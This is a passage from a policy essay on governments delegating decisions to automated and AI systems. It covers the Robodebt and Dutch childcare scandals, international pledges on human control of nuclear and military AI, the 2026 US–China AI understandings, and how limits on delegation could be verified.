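The history is also somewhat reassuring, though Niu doesn't draw that conclusion. The Ming dynasty lasted until 1644, more than two and a half centuries after its founder abolished the premiership, so a state can apparently function for a long time while its ruler mostly signs other people's drafts. Emperors could also replace a secretary with someone else who knew the work, but a ministry would lose that option if nobody could still do its AI system's job.

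### Failures that nobody hears about

Niu also claims that AI could make failures less visible without making them rarer. If one agency makes 1,000 errors and quietly corrects 900, while another makes 150 and corrects 50, the public hears about 100 errors from each. A parliament that judged the agencies by their scandals would think them equally reliable.

To test the idea, Niu compared a United Nations index of online public services with a database of AI failures, compiled from news reports and other public sources, for ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. A rise of 0.1 in a country's index score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any failure there the next year. The index did not predict how many failures a country had per head.

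This is weak evidence. The main result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and a second calculation that is significant could include only six of the countries. The database isn't limited to government systems, so a private company's faulty product counts as much as a tax office's. Niu also accepts that the figures can't show whether a state has fewer failures or hides them. Cases in which investigators later examined the records are more informative.

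### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which critics called Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system took a person's earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

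Someone might earn A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and truthfully report no income while living on benefits for the second half. The system would spread the wages evenly over 26 fortnights and find A$500 of apparently undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when the person had earned nothing. Unless the person supplied further information, the government treated the difference as grounds for a debt.

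According to the court's figures, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The system used simple arithmetic that an engineer would not now call AI, but the case shows what a government did after automating a judgement on a large scale and getting it wrong.

The government kept the scheme running for nearly three more years. By the end of 2016 it faced heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry that later examined it. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, concluded that the averaging was unlawful. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports about 929,000 reviews of benefit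 recipients from early 2017 onwards, compared with 220,000 before. Four-fifths of the reviews therefore came after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had, in the commission's view, become apparent.

A tribunal could cancel one person's debt without changing the rule that produced it. Appeals correct a system only if someone with power over it reads the rulings. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish benefits rulings with important legal conclusions, and that departments bring significant ones to the attention of senior officials.

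Officials did some of the most important filtering of information in Robodebt, which Niu presents as an automated layer that kept people's suffering from the cabinet until it was too large to ignore. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one official intentionally misled another department in 2015, while that department was helping to prepare the proposal for cabinet. A second official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, in 2017. The failure was also visible to the public. In December 2016 the responsible minister went on television to warn people that the government would track them down and that they might end up in prison.

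Ministers could have ended Robodebt at any time, but it took a court challenge to make them act. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a risk-scoring algorithm, though its role is easy to exaggerate. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the tax authority used the algorithm from 2013 to flag benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent, and that the algorithm treated lacking Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some had to repay all the benefits they had ever received because of a trivial mistake. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports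 that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

Niu argues that the algorithm sent people into a process that presumed their guilt, citing the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). The inquiry did not examine risk profiles that used nationality, which were outside its remit. The report blames a rigid law, politicians' zeal to catch fraudsters, and officials who knowingly risked pursuing law-abiding parents. The law had no hardship clause, so caseworkers could do little for parents they believed. A better algorithm would have spared some families an investigation, but the rest would have faced the same rules.

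Dutch courts were slower to help than Australian ones. Administrative judges upheld the harsh approach until October 2019, and the inquiry criticised them for neglecting their duty to protect individuals. Ministries gave parliament information that was late, incomplete or wrong. When the National Ombudsman reported on several hundred families in 2017, officials treated the affair as an isolated case.

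Persistent members of parliament and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept attention on the Dutch child benefits scandal. The whole government resigned in January 2021, and DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported a month later that a fuller inquiry would follow. That November, in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for processing personal data unlawfully.

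In both countries, democratic safeguards eventually worked, but only after most of them had failed for years. It is unclear whether they would work as well against a more capable system. The averaging error is simple enough for a journalist to explain in two sentences, but a model that weighed hundreds of details about each family might make errors with no pattern that a reporter or judge could describe.

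### Announcements and working systems

Governments have since announced much more ambitious plans. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which was to use AI to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services and to suggest amendments. Officials forecast at the time that it would cut the time needed to make a law by up to 70 per cent, but that figure doesn't show who would decide what the law says. If lawyers usually leave the AI's drafts unchanged, the state has delegated lawmaking in much the way the Ming emperors did, whereas if they rewrite them, it has only made drafting faster.

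In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI avatar called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Diella had previously helped citizens find documents on a government website. The decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Diella's title is little evidence of how much he delegated. It matters more whether the software scores bids, whether officials may change the scores, and whether a losing company can see why it lost.

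Less showy uses of AI may have more influence. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. He needed no decree or budget to do so, and such a habit leaves few records for investigators to find.

Official counts do little to separate plans from actual use. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) cites about 1,200 AI "use cases" in US federal agencies in 2022. The definition covered challenges or opportunities that AI "may solve", which could include an idea in a planning document. The paper also mentions that AI was already in use to search for fraud in claims to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people.

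### Savings, scandals and rivals

Domestic motives explain the two scandals better than foreign competition does. Robodebt began as a budget measure that was supposed to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The Dutch inquiry describes politicians who wanted cheap administration and a hard line on fraud. Neither record indicates that ministers acted because another country had automated its benefits office.

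Rama's motive was also largely domestic, since Albanians have long complained about corruption in public contracts. That corruption is also an obstacle to joining the European Union, but wanting to meet entry requirements is different from fearing a rival. The Emirates fit the rivalry argument best, because they work hard to attract foreign companies, partly by offering quick, predictable rules.

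Rivalry could still encourage automation indirectly. If a government doubles its defence budget because of a hostile neighbour, its finance ministry will look for savings in tax and benefits offices. The minister who automates those offices will honestly say that the reason was money, so someone who read only that minister's papers would not see that rivalry played a part. But the pressure to automate is much weaker here than in air defence, because the government could also raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending.

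### Taking a civil function back

Once the government decided to stop Robodebt, doing so was easy because officials could fall back on a method the agency had never abandoned. About 202,000 people in the class action had debts calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar records instead of averages. A government loses some revenue when it halts such a scheme, but it may lose an airfield within minutes if it switches off a missile battery during a raid.

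Repairing the damage has taken far longer. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million under a first settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of individually assessed payments, more than eight years after the averaging stopped. Refunds cannot undo all of the damage. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt she says he did not owe.

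The Dutch repair effort gives an idea of how much work individual judgement takes when a state has to supply it in bulk. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), counts 69,577 applicants by the end of 2025, of whom the government had recognised 43,753 as victims. Each applicant who went through the full assessment got a personal case handler, who wrote down the parent's story and reconstructed what had happened year by year. About 14,740 parents, a third of all recognised victims, had been missed by a quick first check and were recognised only when somebody had more time and information.

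Generous review can also produce wrong decisions. NL Times (2026) reported in June that, according to its sources, the government had wrongly compensated about 20,000 parents. The ministry said officials had assumed their records of letters to parents were incomplete, so they believed parents who said no letter had arrived. If the figure is right, almost half of the recognised victims should not have qualified. The 2020 inquiry had already found poor information management in every ministry it examined, and a state cannot reliably reverse a decision if it no longer knows how it made it.

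An agency that relied on AI for most of its decisions could have a worse version of this problem. Its staff might keep a machine-written summary of each case and rarely open the documents behind it. An appeal would then depend on a file nobody had read, and perhaps on a version of the model that the supplier had since withdrawn.

Human review of automated decisions would also need enough staff. Suppose an agency makes a million automated decisions a year, citizens appeal against 1 per cent of them, and each appeal takes an official four hours. The agency would need about 25 full-time reviewers. If a faulty update raised the appeal rate to 20 per cent, it would need 500. A finance ministry would see little reason to pay for the other 475 in years when the system worked well, so the agency might not discover how much it depended on the system until it failed.

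Shared suppliers could spread such a failure. If the tax, benefits and immigration offices all use one company's model, an update could change decisions in all three on the same day. If the government then asked an auditor to check the results, the auditor might be using the same model.

The Royal Commission proposed a clear route to review, published rules and algorithms that outside experts can examine, and a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian government accepted all 56 of the commission's formal recommendations, at least in principle. These measures would help most with systems like Robodebt, whose rules fit on a page. An outside expert would learn much less from a large language model's published code about why it rejected a particular claim.

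### Depending on suppliers abroad

A government can also lose control of a function its officials fully understand if it rents the AI from abroad. The foreign company might raise its prices, change its terms or go bankrupt, or its own government might order it to stop the service. Srivastava and Bullock quote a French government commission warning that weak control of AI amounts to "one-way dependence on other countries". McBride says the European Union relies entirely on the United States for most of its technology needs.

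Davidson thinks this dependence could become extreme. He told Gultasli that the United States might end up controlling nearly all of the most powerful systems, and that access to them could matter as much to a country's security as access to talented people does now. A supplier could have legitimate reasons to cut off that access. A model that is excellent at writing software may also be excellent at breaking into computers, and Davidson cited reports that Anthropic had held back such a model from wide release for that reason. A ministry in another country that had planned its new tax system around the model would have no say in that decision.

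States that export administrative technology compete partly for the influence they gain when other governments depend on it. Economic rivalry is therefore more direct here than in the benefits cases. In one of McBride's scenarios, China builds the digital infrastructure for most of the world's governments because the United States has withdrawn or failed to invest and Europe has fallen short. The buyer may still benefit, since a poor country could get working public services years earlier than if it had built everything itself.

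Many governments have responded with plans for "sovereign AI". India has declared that it must have its own, though Srivastava and Bullock note doubts that it can. The American chipmaker Nvidia promotes its chips as essential to such plans, so a country may reduce its dependence on one foreign supplier by depending on another. Srivastava and Bullock expect states to seek both authority over AI companies and those companies' help in governing, two aims that conflict. For example, a regulator that needs a firm's model for its own work will be reluctant to ban it.

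Open models can partly reduce a government's dependence on AI developers. A ministry can download one, run it on its own computers and keep using it whatever the developer does, although it may have to accept a weaker system than its rivals have. Neither an open model nor a domestic supplier helps a minister who can't tell whether an AI-written draft is any good.

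## What states have agreed about human control

Governments that are handing work to AI have also promised to keep people in charge of some of it. Nearly all of these promises are political statements that a government can drop without breaking any law. Their value depends on who made them, what they cover, and whether anyone else would notice if a government dropped them.

### Nuclear weapons

In a joint paper at the August 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

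The Soviet false alarm of 1983 shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a state gave the job of Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer who judged the alarm false, to a program that assessed warnings and passed on those it judged serious. The state's leader would still decide whether to launch, which would be consistent with what Biden and Xi affirmed. But the state would break the 2022 commitment if assessing a warning counts as "critical to informing" the decision. It is hard to think of anything more critical, but the three governments did not define "critical".

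Seven nuclear-armed states have made some statement of this kind, according to an Arms Control Association list last reviewed in July 2026. Israel and North Korea are not on it.

| State | Statement | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 joint paper; May 2026 report to the NPT conference | Yes |
| Britain | 2022 joint paper; 2022 defence AI strategy | Yes |
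| France | 2022 joint paper, noted again in its 2026 report | Yes |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 summit text that repeats the joint paper's wording | Yes |
| China | 2024 statement with Biden; November 2025 white paper | No |
| Russia | 2026 report to the NPT conference | Unclear |
| India | February 2026 speech in Geneva | Unclear |

Some of the wording is less strict than it appears. Russia's report gives human involvement and judgement "a decisive role" in the nuclear field but does not specify at which stages. India's foreign secretary promised that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", which could cover moving or alerting weapons as well as firing them, but probably not analysing a radar signal. In its white paper, China wanted weapons under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". That aim covers a machine that acts without orders, but not one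 whose bad advice leads to an authorised order.

Britain promised "human political control" "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves it free to use AI in those systems. The word "political" adds a requirement that the other commitments lack. Under Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, a low-level official would still have decided whether to fire, which arguably satisfies the wording that Biden and Xi used. But no political leader would have been in control, so a similar British system would break Britain's promise.

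The American wording has also shifted. The Biden administration's 2022 promise of a human in the loop repeated the joint paper's phrase "all actions critical". The Trump administration's May 2026 report promised a human in the loop "in all cases", but "for informing and executing" the decision, and did not mention each critical action. On a strict reading, one person anywhere in the chain that informs the president would now be enough. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the drafters intended this change or were only shortening the sentence.

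Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. The 2026 NPT conference might have turned the separate national statements into a shared one, but it ended in May without agreement on any outcome document, even after its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

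These promises are easy to make because most leaders want to keep launch authority anyway. In the two-state game, it probably belongs in the bottom row of the table, where neither state would delegate, regardless of what the other did. The statements could still help if one government wrongly suspected another of automating its launch orders. They help much less with early warning, where faster software is more tempting and China has promised nothing specific.

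### Military AI in general

The broadest American initiative is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the State Department presented in February 2023 and revised that November. It is not legally binding. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

Unlike most of the texts on human control, the Declaration covers decision-support systems, and even software for military payrolls. Endorsing states agree that they should train the people who use or approve military AI, partly to reduce automation bias. They should test systems, have senior officials oversee those with serious consequences, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Declaration sets no minimum for how much people must decide, so an army could do all of this and still give an officer 45 seconds per target.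 The February version included the nuclear commitment from the 2022 joint paper, but the November version left it out.

A series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) is meant to bring in more countries. About sixty, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at Seoul in 2024, but China did not. The Blueprint repeats the wording of the 2022 joint paper on nuclear weapons almost exactly, so Pakistan endorsed that wording when it endorsed the Blueprint.

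At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Its principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, since governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries moved fast. That comparison may be too pessimistic. If governments would accept limits that their rivals also accepted, they are in an assurance game. The lack of signatures from the two largest military powers is then especially damaging, because other governments base their expectations on them.

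### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members, including the United States, Russia and China, endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. But a person can be responsible for a weapon without taking part in each decision to fire, as the commander of a fully automatic missile battery can be.

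Since 2024 a group of experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group's working description covers weapons that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening in those tasks. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A drone that looked for its own targets would fit this description. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, would not, because a person formally selects each target.

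Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into an international agreement. In a December 2024 comment on a UN resolution, it accepted human control as an important constraint on AI weapons but objected that international law does not clearly define this phrase and several similar ones. The objection suits a government that wants no new treaty, but nobody has in fact agreed how much time or information makes control meaningful. Treaties often define their own terms, so negotiators could agree on a definition in the treaty itself.

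China has said it would support banning some autonomous weapons, but in a 2022 paper it defined the unacceptable ones very narrowly. They would be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon had to meet all five conditions to be unacceptable, an off switch would be enough to make it acceptable. The imaginary air-defence battery in its final, fully automatic form would then be acceptable, because commanders could always turn it off, even if doing so during a raid would be disastrous.

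UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states in 2023 to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In a General Assembly committee in November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution to complete the Geneva group's draft with a view to negotiating, and five voted against, among them Russia and the United States. However, the group works by consensus, so one determined opponent can block the text. The group's mandate led up to a review conference in November 2026. Even with a mandate to negotiate, a treaty in force would be a long way off, and it would cover weapons that select and engage targets but not software that advises people who do so.

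### Washington and Beijing in 2026

With the UN talks moving slowly, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have been dealing directly. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese leaders had long spoken about control in broad terms. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a research institute that campaigns on AI risk, quotes Xi calling for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control".

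At a meeting in New York in September, US officials led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China confirmed the channel and the dialogue in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

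The two governments described the rest of the visit differently. The White House said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, but Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence". This could cause confusion, since most people who write about superintelligence mean machines far beyond human ability. If the term means all AI, a promise about "super intelligence" should cover a present-day targeting program, but an official who wanted to avoid the commitment could claim that it did not.

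China's account of the September talks also included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control". The passages on AI that Yonhap quoted from the fact sheet contain no equivalent. Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave another account in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI and had pointed out that the two countries should build on their strengths "rather than guard against each other". He did not mention military AI.

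The incident channel does not by itself restrict either side. Lonergan classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals less opaque to each other. It has no means of enforcement or verification. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. An American AI agent that broke into a Chinese power company might qualify, as might a Chinese drone that fired on the wrong ship. Three false alarms in a week from an early-warning program might matter more than either, but military leaders would prefer to keep them quiet.

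Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had gone further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called this very important and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it.

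The Chinese accounts of the meeting do not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article presents this as Xi's own statement, and the only joint agreement it reports is to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole. In the Chinese-language version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), Trump proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

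No agreed text appears to be public, so the evidence is a finance minister's spoken summary, given one day later, of a conversation between two other people. The summary is plausible because it resembles both Xi's general principle and the 2024 nuclear statement. Xi may have accepted the military version in private and left it out of the published account. He may instead have repeated his usual sentence about human control, which the American side heard as a commitment about weapons. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

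Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An understanding between the two leaders is compatible with that position, but it does not bind other countries' armed forces.

### What counts as "major" and "involved"

Bessent gave versions of the understanding that would have very different effects. He first spoke of people being involved in "any" military decision the technology makes. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

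The American campaign against Iran, which had more than 13,000 targets, shows how much the scope of the rule matters. If the rule applies to launching a major operation, one decision by the president satisfied it, and software could then have chosen and struck every target. If it applies to any military decision, a person had to take part more than 13,000 times. The phrase about "major military actions" falls somewhere in between. A raid that kills a head of state is presumably major and a drone strike on one lorry presumably is not, but most of the 13,000 targets lay between those extremes.

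A threshold based on size could also miss the actions most likely to start a war. The automated steps in the imagined South China Sea crisis were all non-lethal, and each might have counted as minor. A better test might be whether the other side could mistake an action for the start of an attack, though each government would have to guess what its rival's software classifies as a threat.

"Involved" is just as open to interpretation. It describes an officer who studies a target for an hour and rejects it. It arguably also describes an officer with two seconds to stop a missile, or a commander who wrote the firing rules last month and will read the log tomorrow. The 2022 joint paper asked for "control and involvement", which suggests that the two terms were meant to differ. Bessent mentioned only involvement, apart from ruling out autonomy in major actions. Experiments on people who oversee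 machines give little reason to think that involvement alone is enough to catch many mistakes.

Governments may want the words to stay vague. Perry World House lists the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new as one of the obstacles to such agreements. Two states can both accept the word "involved" because neither has to change anything. Even so, a vague understanding gives officials something to refine at the next meeting, and an officer who wants to keep a person in the process can cite it against a colleague who doesn't. The Pentagon set the timetable for its new Autonomous Warfare Command ten days after Bessent spoke, and nothing in his wording prevented it from doing so.

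### How far up the ladder the promises reach

States' international promises cover firing without approval, the last of the imaginary air-defence command's four steps, more than the other three. They also cover nuclear launch at some length.

| What the AI system does | Promises that apply | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts information | For nuclear decisions, the 2022 joint paper and the Seoul Blueprint; otherwise the Political Declaration's advice on training and testing | Any amount of sorting in a conventional war |
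| Recommends, and a person approves | The Political Declaration's advice | How long people have, and how often they depart from the advice |
| Acts unless a person stops it | Bessent's account, if the action is "major" | Whether a veto counts as involvement |
| Acts without anyone taking part | Bessent's account, if "major"; the draft in the UN talks; for nuclear launch, the statements of seven states | Smaller conventional actions, unless a treaty comes into force |
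| Decides tax, benefits or permit applications | None of the military texts | Everything |

These commitments don't limit decision support because almost all of them concern whether a person takes part, and with decision support a person always does. Maven could recommend all 13,000 targets, and officers could approve all of them, without breaking any commitment described here.

Conventional strikes below the "major" level are the other large gap. Governments are unlikely to regard one shot from a missile battery as a major military action, so the command could complete all four steps and remain within the Shenzhen understanding. It might want to do so for missile defence, since few people would object to a machine shooting down an incoming missile, and requiring an officer's approval would lead to more deaths. But the same wording would also exempt a drone that chose which lorries to attack.

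The promises also leave out most of what a state would need to reverse a decision to delegate. The Political Declaration calls for people to understand their systems and be able to switch them off, but no state has promised another that it will keep enough trained officers to do a job by hand. A government could honour every statement it has made about human control and still lose the last people who know how to plan an air defence when they retire.

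In civil administration, the nearest thing to an international commitment is the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024. It applies to public authorities but exempts national defence. Its members must ensure suitable oversight of AI systems and give people whose rights are seriously affected a way to challenge the result. These duties protect people who receive wrong decisions, and would have helped the victims of the Dutch and Australian benefits scandals, but they would not oblige a ministry to keep officials who could run its tax system without AI.

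## Whether limits on delegation could be checked and kept

A missile crew could require an officer's approval for every shot during a foreign inspection and switch to automatic fire that evening. A government considering restraint therefore needs to know how much it could learn about its rival's forces, and whether restraint would still make sense if it learned very little.

### Why governments might want limits

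Every government wants to command its own forces, so it would lose almost nothing by accepting some limits on delegation. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that armed forces want weapons that work and like to keep full control of them, especially those that can cause mass destruction. Chris McGuire, a former US arms control official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, thinks that leaving the first nuclear launch to the president means a few very stressful minutes, while automating it would add a lot of risk for little benefit. A government that agrees with him would keep this limit even without a treaty.

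Governments also benefit from each other's restraint. McGuire points out that accident-prone weapons in other countries would be very bad for the United States. China warned in a 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

The shared interest is weaker if a ruler fears his own soldiers. Horowitz expects some autocrats to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces, because AI reduces the number of people who could disobey a launch order.

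### Why it is hard to see what a rival has delegated

Horowitz notes that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a weapon is. Even an attack may not reveal it. Lawfare recounts a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that one had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way, though he acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. The wreckage would probably look the same whether the drone or its operator had chosen the target.

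Inspection would also expose secrets. Someone who could read a battery's software might learn how it chooses targets, and so how to fool it. Horowitz adds that shared information might help a rival make its own AI more reliable and therefore more effective in war.

Decision-support systems are harder still to check, because a careful review and a two-second glance both end with an officer's approval.

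Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote that arms agreements always raise the fear that a cheat will gain an advantage in war. They thought how much checking was needed would depend partly on the weapons' military importance and on how easily inspectors could tell forbidden weapons from permitted ones. Both factors suggest that limits on automated command would need extensive checking, since automated command may matter a great deal militarily and a forbidden system may differ from a permitted one by only a line of code.

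### How much checking is enough

A state needs less proof that its rival is complying if the rival has little to gain by cheating. In the earlier assurance game, a solo lead was worth 2 and each delegation added an accident risk of 3, so each state wanted to hold back only if the other did. A government that sees a 40 per cent chance of its rival delegating expects −3.2 from holding back and −3.0 from delegating, so it delegates. If visits to the rival's bases lower its estimate to 20 per cent, the figures become −1.6 and −2.0, and it holds back. Visits that bring the estimate below one in three are enough, even if they don't prove that the rival is honest.

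Reassurance fails in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a solo lead was worth 5, because each state did better by 2 if it delegated, whatever the other did. Restraint then depends on detecting cheating and responding to it. Suppose both states look five years ahead, and the victim also delegates once it discovers the cheating. A state that cheats undetected for three years gains 6 and then loses 12 over the remaining two, but one that goes undetected for four years gains 8 and loses only 6. Inspectors therefore have about three years to find the violation.

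That might be enough time to discover a large automated force. It does not help against a crew that changes a setting on the first night of a war, because the resulting advantage could decide the war before anyone responds.

### What earlier agreements let rivals see

Past agreements differed greatly in what they allowed each side to observe.

| Agreement | What the other side could observe | How it fared |
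|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | A message from the other government | Leaders used it in several crises |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | The movements and signals of nearby ships | It slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Very little, since it has no formal verification | The Soviet Union secretly violated it on a large scale |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Missiles, bases and the destruction of banned weapons | The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, but the treaty ended in 2019 |
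| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Declared sites, and others through "challenge inspections" | No member has ever used a challenge inspection |

A hotline lets a government explain an action that its rival might misread. During the 1967 Middle East war, Washington used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading for a US ship that Israel had attacked. However, the caller can lie, and the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the Pentagon.

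The Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and mock attacks, and naval officers met regularly to review complaints. Each captain could see whether the ship opposite was following the rules. Even with this advantage, Horowitz credits the agreement with only mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict.

Verification can't make a government stop cheating, even when it reveals the cheating to a rival. The INF Treaty banned a class of missiles and allowed inspectors to check compliance. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which was allowed. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. The treaty still collapsed after the United States accused Russia of building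 a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied.

The biological and chemical weapons conventions suggest that a right to inspect is useful only if states are willing to use it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the biological convention as notoriously violated and reports that nobody has carried out a challenge inspection under the chemical one.

AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement. Researchers study a model's internal calculations to try to work out what it is doing, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says these methods can't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

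Staff and training facilities are easier to inspect than software. An air-defence command that can still operate manually needs instructors, simulators, a training school and enough officers to fill the shifts, and foreign inspectors could check all of these without reading any code. A state could fake them, but a convincing fake would cost nearly as much as the real thing. Inspectors could learn whether the state was able to return air defence to human control, an ability that no existing pledge covers, but they couldn't tell whether officers would be in charge during a war.

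### Reporting accidents

Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Armed forces would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and tell each other when one malfunctions. Suppose an unmanned Chinese boat rams an American destroyer at night. If Beijing quickly reports a navigation failure and recalls every boat of that model, the American captain has reason to believe that nobody meant to attack.

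China could also ram the destroyer on purpose and blame the software. Horowitz acknowledges that it is hard to show a software failure was an accident. The recall helps, because a lying government would have to give up working boats to support its story, and the story would become less believable with each use. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is a more limited version of this idea. Bessent wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own AI models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

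It also matters which officials are talking. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), but an officer with a false missile warning would need to reach another military officer within minutes. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. A military channel may be better suited to such warnings.

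The easiest way for a state to cheat is to not report an incident. This is risky if the incident happened at sea or across a border, because the rival may already know about it, so the two states could start by requiring notices of such incidents. But the rival would probably never learn of a fault inside a command post, and officers would have strong reasons to hide it.

### Pausing machines that react to each other

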